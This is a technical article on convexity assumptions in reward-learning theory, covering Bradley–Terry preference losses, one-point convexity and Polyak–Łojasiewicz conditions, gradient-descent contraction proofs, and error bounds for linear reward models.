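# Convexity assumptions in reward-learning theory and when they fail for neural reward models

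## Reward learning and the kinds of convexity

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that uses people's choices or actions to estimate what they want. It produces a reward model, a function r_θ with adjustable parameters θ that scores a response or a whole course of behaviour. A second stage of training then adjusts a policy, the system that writes or acts, until its behaviour scores well. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way in 2022, and the method has since become standard for large language models.

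Most theorems about reward learning assume something about the shape of the training loss, which measures how poorly a given setting of the parameters fits the human data. If the loss is convex, it is shaped like a bowl, so a procedure that keeps stepping downhill ends at the bottom, and the rest of the proof can build on that. The loss is generally not convex for neural networks, so theorists have replaced convexity with several weaker conditions, which differ considerably in what they imply.

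### From comparisons to a policy

The usual raw material is a pile of comparisons. A person reads a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. Write η_θ for the score gap, r_θ(x, y₁) − r_θ(x, y₂). The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the gap into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(η_θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

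A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives the first response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means looking for the parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate. In practice a computer minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over n comparisons:

Loss(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−η_θ,i)),

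with each gap taken as chosen minus rejected. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the loss. A pair that it ranks wrongly by a wide margin adds roughly the size of the gap. Where people rank K responses at once, the InstructGPT procedure splits the ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs and uses the same loss.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its predictions, and the data can't determine the overall level. The model also implies that preferences tend to be transitive. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that real preferences break these assumptions. People prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities dominate different comparisons, and annotators disagree with each other. Most of the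 theorems assume that Bradley–Terry holds exactly.

Policy training then maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy π_ref, usually the language model before this stage. The divergence measures how far the trained policy's probability distribution has moved from the reference policy's, so subtracting it penalises drift. In the exact solution, the probability of a response is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_θ(x, y)/β). Because the score is in the exponent, an error of 0.5 in the gap between two responses' scores changes their odds by a factor of about 150 when β = 0.1.

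Rewards can also be inferred from recordings of an expert at work, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. In its maximum-entropy version, the expert follows a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The denominator of a demonstration's likelihood is therefore a sum over every trajectory the expert could have taken from the same start, whereas a pairwise comparison involves only two responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply the same estimator to both kinds of data for linear rewards, but their error bound for demonstrations grows with the number of possible trajectories, which can be enormous. When the sum has too many terms to compute, algorithms commonly estimate it by training a policy inside the reward-fitting loop. *Understanding Inverse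 Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) studies this setting with neural rewards, where even the smoothness of the objective holds only up to an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the network's width.

### What a guarantee can claim

A guarantee about this pipeline may concern statistics, optimisation or transfer, and papers do not always keep these apart.

The statistical claim is that the data determine the reward. Zhu and colleagues prove such a result for a linear reward with d parameters. With n comparisons, the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate falls like √(d/n) when measured along the directions the comparisons cover. They define the estimate as a minimiser of the loss, and computing it is a separate problem.

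That separate matter is the optimisation claim, that a particular algorithm, started at a particular place, reaches the minimiser or something nearly as good.

Transfer is the claim that the policy trained on the learned reward does well under the true one. It is measured by suboptimality, the true reward of the best policy minus that of the trained policy. Transfer does not follow from the other two claims. Zhu and colleagues construct a one-step decision problem with four actions in which the policy that picks the highest-scoring action has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 for every sample size above one, even though the estimation error goes to zero in the sense just described. Conversely, the data may leave the reward undetermined without harming the policy. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists rewards that differ by a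 positive scale factor, or only on transitions the agent can never reach, and that may still produce the same behaviour.

Convexity helps optimisation because every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum. Its stronger forms also help statistical estimation. If the loss curves upward at some minimum rate, parameters with nearly minimal loss must lie near the minimiser, so sampling noise in the loss can shift the estimate only a little. Transfer depends on coverage, meaning how well the training comparisons represent the behaviour of the policy being judged. Curvature helps transfer only indirectly, in that a linear reward's loss can curve in every parameter direction only if the comparisons covered every direction.

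### Five conditions on a loss

Let f be the loss, f⋆ its lowest value, θ⋆ a minimiser, and ∇f the gradient, which points uphill.

A function is convex if, for all θ and θ′,

f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) + ⟨∇f(θ), θ′ − θ⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product. A line segment between any two points on the graph of a convex function never passes below the graph. The function may be flat across a region where it reaches its minimum, so it may have many minimisers, and it may rise very slowly near that region.

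Strong convexity adds (μ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² to the right-hand side of the first-order convexity inequality, for some μ > 0. The function then curves at least as much as a fixed parabola in every direction and has exactly one minimizer.

Both definitions compare every point with every other. One-point convexity compares each point of a region with a single fixed minimiser:

⟨∇f(θ), θ − θ⋆⟩ ≥ 0, or in the strong form ⟨∇f(θ), θ − θ⋆⟩ ≥ δ‖θ − θ⋆‖².

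A function of this kind is like a crumpled funnel. Its sides may have ridges and creases, but the downhill direction at every point leads partly inwards, towards the same drain. *Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation* (Li and Yuan, 2017) uses the strong form and shows that whether the inequality holds can depend heavily on the region. The paper's small network satisfies it with δ = 0.03 only after an opening phase of training, during which the gradient may point away from the solution. An approximate version subtracts a constant ε from the right-hand side, which allows the gradient to point away from θ⋆ within a distance √(ε/δ) of it, but not farther out.

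The function x² + 3 sin²x satisfies the strong one-point inequality on the whole line, with δ ≈ 0.69, but it is not convex, because its second derivative is negative between x ≈ 0.96 and x ≈ 2.19. Its slope, 2x + 3 sin 2x, is positive for every x above zero and negative for every x below, so moving downhill always leads to zero.

With the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition θ⋆ drops out of the formula altogether:

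½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ μ(f(θ) − f⋆).

A loss that satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality can look like a valley with a winding, level river at the bottom. The ground slopes everywhere above the river, and its minimum steepness increases with height. Every stationary point (a point of zero gradient) is therefore a global minimum, though there may be infinitely many. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, trace the inequality to 1963 and give a short proof that it makes the excess loss of gradient descent shrink by a constant factor at each step.

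Weak gradient domination comes from the study of policy training, where one climbs a value J instead of descending a loss. In the form that Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, use when the parameters are unconstrained, it reads

J⋆ − J(θ) ≤ χ‖∇J(θ)‖ + ψ.

This condition allows many local maxima, but none can be more than ψ below the global maximum. When ψ = 0, every local maximum is global, and the condition becomes gradient domination. It resembles the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition but doesn't square the gradient norm. This makes it weaker near the optimum, where the gradient norm is small and its square is even smaller.

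In *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods* (2023), the additive error ψ reflects the limited expressiveness of the policy class and is small for rich neural policies. In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024), part of it comes from the noise a learner adds to explore. Gradient domination can also depend on coverage. According to *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), a small gradient guarantees a nearly optimal policy only if the states the policy visits adequately cover those of some optimal policy. Noise still limits learning under gradient domination, even with ψ = 0. Cesani and colleagues prove that in the worst case any algorithm then needs on the order of 1/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best value.

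### Which condition implies which

Karimi and colleagues order most of these conditions by strength. In the central step, strong one-point convexity implies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, provided the gradient is M-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at a rate of at most M. The inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, so the one-point inequality gives ‖∇f(θ)‖ ≥ δ‖θ − θ⋆‖. The Lipschitz assumption gives f(θ) − f⋆ ≤ (M/2)‖θ − θ⋆‖². Together, these give Polyak–Łojasiewicz with constant δ²/M. (The published proof omits the square on δ, evidently by mistake.) For x² + 3 sin²x, where M = 8, the formula gives about 0.06; Karimi and colleagues give a more conservative 1/32.

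Similar short arguments give the other arrows. In the table, B is the radius of a ball that contains the parameters and the minimiser.

| From | To | Side condition | Resulting constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity (μ) | Strong one-point convexity | None | δ = μ |
| Strong one-point convexity (δ) | Polyak–Łojasiewicz | M-Lipschitz gradient | δ²/M |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz (μ) | Gradient domination, ψ = 0 | Excess loss at most E | χ = √(E/2μ) |
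| Convexity | Gradient domination, ψ = 0 | Parameters in the ball | χ = 2B |
| Approximate one-point convexity (δ, ε) | Weak gradient domination | M-Lipschitz gradient, parameters in the ball | χ = MB/δ, ψ = Mε/(2δ) |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz (μ) | Strong one-point convexity | f convex, with a single minimiser and a Lipschitz gradient | δ = μ/2 |

The fourth row needs the ball to bound the distance to the minimiser. Convexity alone gives f(θ) − f⋆ ≤ ⟨∇f(θ), θ − θ⋆⟩, and the right-hand side is at most the gradient norm times that distance. Without a bound on the distance, a small gradient would not guarantee that f(θ) is close to f⋆. *Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods in Weakly Smooth Settings* (2021) takes the same step for policies, starting from a first-order condition that resembles convexity and multiplying by the diameter of the parameter set.

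Several converses fail. The function θ⁴ is convex but violates Polyak–Łojasiewicz, because near zero its squared gradient shrinks faster than its value. As a function of two parameters, θ₁² is convex and satisfies Polyak–Łojasiewicz, but it is not strongly one-point convex towards any fixed minimiser, because its gradient is zero wherever θ₁ = 0. This second case is easy to misread in the literature because Karimi and colleagues state their one-point condition, which they call the restricted secant inequality, with respect to the *nearest* minimiser, and θ₁² satisfies that version. Their theorem that the condition is equivalent to Polyak–Łojasiewicz for convex functions therefore carries over to a fixed θ⋆ only when the minimiser is unique. Bradley–Terry losses have the same kind of flat direction, since changing a parameter that raises all scores equally leaves the loss unchanged. Zhu and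 colleagues constrain the entries of θ to sum to zero to make the true parameter identifiable.

### Convex in the scores, not always in the parameters

Whether the Bradley–Terry loss is convex depends on which variable it is a function of. It is convex in the score gap η, because log(1 + e^(−η)) has second derivative σ(η)(1 − σ(η)), which is positive everywhere. If each response's score were a free parameter, the loss would also be convex in the vector of scores for any preference data. It would not be strongly convex, because the second derivative falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to about 0.007 at a gap of 5 and about 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Proofs that require a minimum curvature therefore have to bound the gaps, typically by bounding the features and the parameters.

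Training moves the parameters, however, and the scores only follow. Differentiating the loss of one comparison twice with respect to θ gives

σ(η)(1 − σ(η)) ∇η ∇ηᵀ − σ(−η) ∇²η.

The first term never contributes negative curvature. If the score gap is linear in θ, the second term is zero and the loss is also convex in the parameters. Karimi and colleagues describe ordinary logistic regression as a strictly convex function composed with a linear map, and show that it satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition on any closed and bounded set. If the score gap is nonlinear in θ, the second term can have either sign.

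A reward model with only two weights, a and b, can have a non-convex loss. Suppose its score is ab times a single feature, the feature is 1 higher for the first of two responses, and people prefer that response 73% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the score gap is 1, which happens wherever ab = 1, for example at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Halfway between these points, at (0, 0), the gradient is zero but the loss is 0.69 instead of 0.58. This rules out convexity, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and strong one-point convexity on any region that contains both (0, 0) and a minimiser. If a single weight c replaces ab, the same loss becomes convex, even though the data and the set of possible rewards are unchanged.

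*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the strong convexity assumed in its convergence guarantee does not directly apply to neural networks, and names the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition among the more realistic substitutes. But Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep networks have stationary points that are not optimal, which this condition rules out. A neural reward model can therefore satisfy the condition on at most part of its parameter space, and a proof that uses it must show that training stays in that part.

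### Two senses of Lipschitz

Convexity assumptions seldom travel alone. Their most common companion is a Lipschitz bound on the reward, and the phrase has two meanings. A reward is Lipschitz in its parameters if, for every prompt and response,

|r_θ(x, y) − r_θ′(x, y)| ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖.

Convergence theory needs the reward to be Lipschitz in its parameters, because the error in the scores is then at most a constant L times the error in the parameters. For a linear reward ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, where φ lists the features of a response, this means that no feature vector is longer than L, and Zhu and colleagues state the condition in that form. In the two-weight example, the derivative with respect to a is b times the feature, so a finite L exists only if b is bounded. Theory for such a model must therefore bound the parameters before assuming the Lipschitz condition.

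A reward is Lipschitz in its input if similar responses receive similar scores under a fixed θ. This is a form of robustness, and it requires a measure of distance between responses, which is not obvious for text. Being Lipschitz in the input does not imply being Lipschitz in the parameters, or vice versa. For example, a linear reward built on a feature that equals 1 when a response ends in a full stop and 0 otherwise is Lipschitz in its parameters with L = 1, but deleting the full stop can still change the score by the whole weight on that feature.

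## What one-point convexity proves

Under one-point convexity, gradient descent approaches θ⋆ at a predictable rate, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra. It requires a one-point inequality and a gradient bound to hold throughout the region where training takes place:

⟨∇f(θ), θ − θ⋆⟩ ≥ μ‖θ − θ⋆‖² − ε

‖∇f(θ)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ⋆‖

The one-point inequality is the approximate version, with μ in place of the earlier δ. It guarantees that a step downhill makes some progress towards θ⋆. The gradient bound keeps the step from overshooting or moving too far sideways. Here L limits the gradient, not the reward. Any loss whose gradient is L-Lipschitz and vanishes at θ⋆ satisfies the bound.

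### The contraction proof

Gradient descent with step size s moves the parameters from θ to θ − s∇f(θ). Write D for the squared distance ‖θ − θ⋆‖² before the step and D′ for the squared distance after it. Expanding the square gives

D′ = D − 2s⟨∇f(θ), θ − θ⋆⟩ + s²‖∇f(θ)‖².

The one-point inequality limits the middle term and the gradient bound limits the last, so

D′ ≤ (1 − 2sμ + s²L²)D + 2sε.

The factor in front of D is smallest at s = μ/L², where it equals 1 − μ²/L². At twice that step size it is back to 1 and the guarantee has gone. With the best step size,

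D′ ≤ (1 − μ²/L²)D + 2με/L².

Now repeat the step t times. The factor compounds, and the ε terms form a geometric series whose sum is at most (2με/L²)/(μ²/L²) = 2ε/μ. Hence

D_t ≤ (1 − μ²/L²)^t D_0 + 2ε/μ.

If ε = 0, the parameters converge to θ⋆. Otherwise the limiting squared distance is at most 2ε/μ.

With μ = 0.1, L = 1 and ε = 0.001, the step size is 0.1, and each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 0.99 and adds at most 0.0002. The squared distance therefore settles at or below 0.02, and the distance at or below about 0.14. From a starting distance of 1, the distance is at most about 0.16 after 500 steps. For a linear reward whose feature vectors are no longer than 1, a distance of 0.14 puts every score within 0.14 of its value under θ⋆, and every score gap within 0.28.

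The result is sensitive to μ. If μ is 0.01, the factor rises to 0.9999, descent needs about a hundred times as many steps, and the final distance may be as large as 0.45. Smaller steps help only a little. For a general step size s below 2μ/L², the limiting squared distance is 2ε/(2μ − sL²), which falls towards ε/μ as s shrinks. In the example with μ = 0.1, smaller steps reduce the final distance from 0.14 to 0.10 at best.

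*Gradient Descent Is Optimal Under Lower Restricted Secant Inequality* (Guille-Escuret, Goujaud and colleagues, 2022) studies the same pair of assumptions with ε = 0, measuring distance to the nearest minimiser. It obtains the factor 1 − μ²/L² and shows that no algorithm using only gradients and function values, and taking fewer steps than there are parameters, can beat it in the worst case. Momentum and similar accelerations therefore cannot improve the worst-case rate over those steps without a further assumption. For a strongly convex loss with an L-Lipschitz gradient, the standard factor is (1 − 2μ/(μ + L))², or 0.67 with the example's constants, so the squared distance halves in two steps, compared with 69 under one-point convexity. Guille-Escuret and colleagues caution that the two rates are not directly comparable, because the same loss may have better constants under the weaker conditions.

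### Bias, noise and projection

The error ε often comes from a biased gradient. Suppose the exact gradient satisfies the one-point inequality with constant 2μ and no error, but the computed gradient is off by a vector of length at most τ. This bias lowers the inner product by at most τ‖θ − θ⋆‖, which is at most μ‖θ − θ⋆‖² + τ²/(4μ). The inequality therefore still holds with constant μ and ε = τ²/(4μ), and τ = 0.02 gives the ε of the worked example. The gradient bound also needs a small allowance, because a biased gradient need not vanish at θ⋆. This kind of bias arises in inverse reinforcement learning when an algorithm estimates the sum over trajectories from a policy it has not finished training.

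*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) has an early version of the approximate condition. It applies to any update direction g, whether or not g is the gradient of anything:

⟨g, θ − θ⋆⟩ ≥ a‖θ − θ⋆‖² + b‖g‖² − ε.

The term b‖g‖² replaces the gradient bound. For step sizes up to 2b, it cancels the increase in squared distance due to the step's length, and the limiting squared distance is ε/a.

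Random noise behaves differently from bias. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of comparisons, and the errors average to zero. They leave the expected progress towards θ⋆ unchanged but make the steps longer. If the noise has mean squared length v², each step adds up to s²v² to the expected squared distance, whose limit becomes

(2ε + sv²)/(2μ − sL²).

With v = 0.1 and the other constants as before, the limiting distance rises from 0.14 to 0.17. Reducing the step size to 0.01 lowers it to 0.105 but takes about five times as many steps. Shrinking the step size toward zero removes the error due to noise, but not the error due to bias. For ε = 0, Li and Yuan prove that after T steps with a fixed step size proportional to (log T)/(μT), the expected squared distance is of order G²(log T)/(μ²T), where G² bounds the mean squared length of the noisy gradient.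 They assume that the parameters never leave the one-point-convex region.

Noise can break that assumption by throwing the parameters out of the region. Theorists often prevent this by projection, which moves the parameters to the nearest point of a ball of radius B whenever a step ends outside it. Call the outside point q and the nearest point p. Because the ball is convex, the angle at p between the directions to q and to θ⋆ is at least 90 degrees. The side from q to θ⋆ is then the longest in the triangle, so p is closer to θ⋆ than q is, and every bound on D′ still holds.

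Projected descent also cannot get stuck at the edge of the ball when ε = 0. It would stick only where the downhill direction pointed straight out of the ball, but one-point convexity gives that direction a component towards θ⋆. All of this requires B to be large enough that the ball contains θ⋆, because the parameters can never leave the ball.

### Where other stationary points may lie

At a stationary point the gradient is zero, and the one-point inequality reduces to μ‖θ − θ⋆‖² ≤ ε. When ε = 0, only θ⋆ can be stationary, so the region contains no second minimum, saddle point or plateau. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, point out that in a convex region the loss also falls all the way along the straight line from any point to θ⋆. It may still rise and fall along lines that miss θ⋆, so the function need not be convex.

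When ε is above zero, stationary points may lie anywhere within √(ε/μ) of θ⋆ (0.1 in the worked example), but no farther away. Within that radius, the loss may have any number of minima and saddle points, or it may be completely flat, in which case descent that starts there never moves. This is why no choice of step size could guarantee a squared distance below ε/μ.

For a loss with several solutions, the assumption can hold only if ε is so large that the guarantee is of little use. If a second minimiser lies at distance R from θ⋆, ε must be at least μR², so the guaranteed final distance √(2ε/μ) is at least 1.4R. The two-weight reward model's loss is lowest at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are 2.8 apart, so the theorem would guarantee at best a final distance within 4 of whichever is chosen as θ⋆.

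### A network for which Li and Yuan proved the condition

Most theorems assume one-point convexity, but Li and Yuan derived it for a network with two layers. The input x consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each of d hidden units forms a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU, and the output is the total over all units:

f(x, W) = ‖ReLU((I + W)ᵀx)‖₁.

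The identity matrix I gives unit i a fixed connection of weight 1 to input i, and training adjusts W. A teacher network of the same form with weights W⋆ supplies the correct outputs, and the loss is the expected squared error. Because the identity matrix ties each unit to its own input, swapping two columns of W changes the function, so the solution is unique. The theorem covers d ≥ 100 and requires W⋆ and the starting W to have a small spectral norm (the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector). In the proof, the norm of W stays below 1/100 throughout.

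Even so, the loss is not one-point convex at a typical starting point because of a quantity g, the total length of the teacher's weight vectors minus the total length of the student's. When g is large, it dominates the gradient and makes all the student's weight vectors grow or shrink together, regardless of the direction to W⋆. At a random start, g can be of order √d, but the proof of one-point convexity requires it to be at most 0.1.

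Li and Yuan therefore split training into two phases. To prove that g shrinks in Phase I, they track it together with the sum of the columns of W⋆ − W, because each affects how the other changes. If the step size s is small enough, g falls by a factor of at least 1 − sd/2 per step and becomes small within 1/(16s) steps. They also prove that W stays small throughout, which makes projection unnecessary.

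Phase II begins once g is small. A Taylor expansion splits the inner product between the negative gradient and W⋆ − W into three terms, each proportional to the squared distance between W and W⋆. The leading term has a coefficient of π/2, or about 1.57, minus a multiple of g. First-order corrections can reduce it by roughly 1.3 and higher-order ones by 0.085, so the total coefficient is at least 0.03 when g ≤ 0.1. The paper's result for noisy gradients then gives convergence.

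The paper also reports a simulation of the two phases with a 1,500 × 1,500 weight matrix and W⋆ = 0. The inner product was negative at first and turned positive after about 15 steps. During those steps, g shrank while the distance to the solution hardly changed. In another experiment, with 100 inputs and spectral norms of about 0.6, all five runs recovered the teacher's weights, although the norms were about sixty times the proof's limit. The same architecture without the added identity matrix did not recover them. So the theorem's limits look conservative for this network, but the starting point matters a great deal.

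A reward model differs greatly from this setting. It has many layers and is trained on comparisons between texts, and the human choices in those comparisons don't come from a teacher network with the same architecture. Li and Yuan wrote that an extension to multiple layers would be a major breakthrough.

### One-point convexity after smoothing

Kleinberg and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the gradient averaged over a small neighbourhood satisfies the strong one-point inequality with constant c. They use the average because gradient noise scatters the parameters around the point a noiseless step would reach, so stochastic gradient descent responds to the average slope nearby. For instance, the loss x²/2 − 0.3 cos 10x has several local minima within 3 of zero besides the global one at zero. Averaging its gradient over an interval extending π/10 ≈ 0.31 to each side removes the ripple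 and leaves the slope of x²/2, for which c = 1.

The proof leads to the same kind of recursion as before. Let w be the farthest that noise can move the parameters in one step. Each step multiplies the expected squared distance by at most 1 − 2sc + s²L², where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, and adds at most slightly more than w². After enough steps, with probability at least one half, the squared distance is no more than 20 times the level at which these two effects balance. The step size must be large enough for the noise to smooth the loss, but small enough that a step in the right direction does not overshoot θ⋆.

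The theorem is weaker than it first appears. The averaged gradient differs from the gradient at the centre of the neighbourhood by at most Lw, so by the earlier calculation for biased gradients, the original loss satisfies approximate one-point convexity with constant c/2 and ε = L²w²/(2c). Every false minimum therefore lies within Lw/c of θ⋆. The theorem's region for the final parameters is always more than four times as wide, so noiseless descent could not get stuck outside it either. For the rippled parabola, the smallest distance from θ⋆ that the theorem can guarantee is about 45.

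The evidence that noise helps comes from simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues tested descent on a spiky one-dimensional loss, where moderate noise brought all 100 runs close to the target, while descent without noise often stopped at false minima. They leave open whether local one-point convexity can be proved for deep networks.

### The conditions that reward-learning papers use

Papers on reward learning don't seem to assume one-point convexity, either under that name or as a "restricted secant inequality", though some may use a related condition such as star-convexity. For linear rewards the assumption is unnecessary, because strong convexity implies it. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves strong convexity on a ball of parameters, so the contraction proof applies there with ε = 0. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*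 (2026) also derives strong convexity, using bounded features and parameters. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes uniform coverage of the data to make its loss convex.

Other papers measure convexity differently. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves strong convexity in a semi-norm built from the data, which is zero along parameter directions that the comparisons don't cover. Contraction in that semi-norm would not reduce errors in those directions. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the loss is strongly convex in the reward function itself if the set of candidate functions is bounded and convex. But the functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally do not form a convex set.

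*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition to analyze projected gradient descent on linear rewards. For learning from demonstrations, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) assumes that each action's log-probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, which makes the negative log-likelihood strongly convex. It also gives a simple navigation task in which this assumption fails. For neural rewards, *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (2024) applies weak gradient domination to the policy's return, not to the reward model's loss.

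Theorists who study neural reward models may avoid one-point convexity because it allows only one parameter vector as the solution. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and gradient domination allow more than one, but they can be used to prove only that the loss or the return is close to its best value, not that the parameters are close to a particular solution.

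## Linear rewards, where convexity is a theorem

For a linear reward r_θ(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, strong convexity follows from the formula for the loss if the comparisons are varied enough. The d features in φ could be a response's length and its count of factual errors, or several thousand activations from a language model. The proofs require only that φ is known and fixed before training, so that training adjusts only the weights θ.

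### The Hessian of the comparison loss

Let uᵢ be the feature vector of the chosen response in pair i minus that of the rejected one. The score gap ηᵢ = ⟨θ, uᵢ⟩ is linear in θ, so the term that could make the loss curve downwards vanishes. Averaging the other term over n comparisons gives the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian:

∇²Loss(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ σ(ηᵢ)(1 − σ(ηᵢ)) uᵢuᵢᵀ.

Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" flips the signs of uᵢ and ηᵢ but doesn't change the Hessian. At any given θ, the curvature therefore depends on which pairs people compared, not on which responses they preferred. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar fact to reduce labelling costs, choosing an informative set of pairs from the feature vectors alone, before anyone labels them.

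The weight σ(η)(1 − σ(η)) equals 1/(2 + e^η + e^(−η)), which shrinks as the gap grows in either direction. If no gap is larger than R, every weight is at least

γ(R) = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)).

Hence, for any direction v,

vᵀ∇²Loss(θ)v ≥ γ(R) · vᵀΣ_D v,

where Σ_D, the data covariance, is the average of uᵢuᵢᵀ. The right-hand side is positive unless v is orthogonal to every feature difference in the data. So the loss is strongly convex in every direction that the comparisons cover, and completely flat in the directions that they miss.

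When the comparisons cover all directions, the smallest eigenvalue α of Σ_D is positive. The loss is then strongly convex in the ordinary sense with μ = γ(R)α, which gives strong one-point convexity with the same constant. If no feature vector is longer than L, no difference between two of them is longer than 2L, and the gradient is Lipschitz with constant at most L². But α may be small, because the eigenvalues of Σ_D add up to at most 4L² and the smallest is therefore at most 4L²/d. For 4,096 features and L = 1, this bound is about 0.001.

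A linear reward does not guarantee a convex loss if people can do more than choose the better of two trajectories. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people call two trajectories incomparable when neither is better on every objective. They list properties that a model of such answers should have, and prove that with several objectives, no model with those properties has a negative log-likelihood that is convex in the utility difference.

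### From curvature to an error bound

Zhu and colleagues turn this curvature into a bound on the estimation error. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with some true parameter θ⋆. (In this setting θ⋆ is the truth, which the minimiser of the loss only approximates.) No feature vector is longer than L, θ⋆ is no longer than B, and its entries sum to zero. The estimate θ̂ minimises the loss over all parameters that satisfy the same two constraints. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

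‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ).

Here ‖v‖_A stands for √(vᵀAv), C is a universal constant, and λ is any positive number.

The proof weighs curvature against noise. Let Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆. The loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ⋆, so whatever the curvature adds between the two points, the slope at θ⋆ must take away:

(γ/2)‖Δ‖²_(Σ_D) ≤ −⟨∇Loss(θ⋆), Δ⟩.

(The paper leaves out the ½, which C absorbs.) The slope at the true parameter isn't zero, because people's choices are partly random. Each comparison contributes uᵢ times a random error with mean zero and size at most 1. The average of these contributions over n comparisons in d dimensions is typically about √(d/n), measured in a norm that matches the one on the left. Dividing this by the curvature gives √(d/n)/γ, so γ appears squared beside n under the root.

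The term log(1/δ) grows slowly as the chance of failure, δ, shrinks. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% increases the term by about 4, which hardly matters when it is added to d if d is in the thousands.

λ affects only how the error is measured, not training. Adding λI to Σ_D makes errors count even along directions the comparisons miss, where Σ_D alone gives them zero weight. Since θ̂ and θ⋆ both lie in a ball of radius B, they are at most 2B apart, so this term adds at most 4λB² to the squared error. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal. If Σ_D is invertible, λ can be zero, and the Euclidean distance between θ̂ and θ⋆ is at most C√((d + log(1/δ))/(αγ²n)).

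The same argument also gives a bound when the optimiser stops with a loss slightly above the minimum, but with an additional error term.

The condition that the entries sum to zero makes most sense when every response has its own weight. Σ_D then describes a network in which each comparison links two responses. If the network is connected, shifting all scores equally is the only flat direction, and the condition removes it. If the responses fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, a second flat direction remains.

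Requiring the weights to sum to zero is restrictive for general features. If accuracy and politeness are the only features, their weights must be equal and opposite, so no reward could increase with both. Adding a feature that is always zero solves the problem, because its weight can take whatever value makes the sum zero without changing the reward. One of Zhu and colleagues' examples includes such a feature.

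Normalisation cannot make up for missing comparisons. Chen and Tan (2024) show in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* that no algorithm is guaranteed to find the best responses, even with unlimited data of the same kind, if the feature difference between some pair of available responses is not a linear combination of the feature differences between compared responses.

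### What the parameter bound does

The bound B limits how flat the logistic curve can get. A feature difference has length at most 2L and a parameter vector at most B, so no reward gap exceeds R = 2LB. The lemma as printed has LB in the exponent of γ, but the proof in the appendix uses 2LB, as does Zhu and colleagues' companion theorem for rankings split into pairs. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) also has 2LB in the corresponding constant. With L = 1 and B = 5, correcting the exponent makes γ about 150 times smaller, and the bound then requires about 21,000 times as many comparisons.

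B also keeps the estimate finite when some θ ranks every pair in the data correctly. Suppose the only feature records whether a response cites a source, and people preferred the response with a citation in all ten comparisons. The loss is then log(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps falling as θ grows. It has no minimiser, so a one-point inequality, which is stated relative to a minimiser, can't apply. Ten out of ten doesn't imply an infinitely strong preference, since it happens 62% of the time when the true reward gap is 3.

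Statisticians call such data separable, and they are hard to avoid with many features. If the feature differences are linearly independent, which is typical when d is at least n, some θ ranks every pair as labelled, even if the labels are random. Scaling up that θ without limit drives the loss towards zero.

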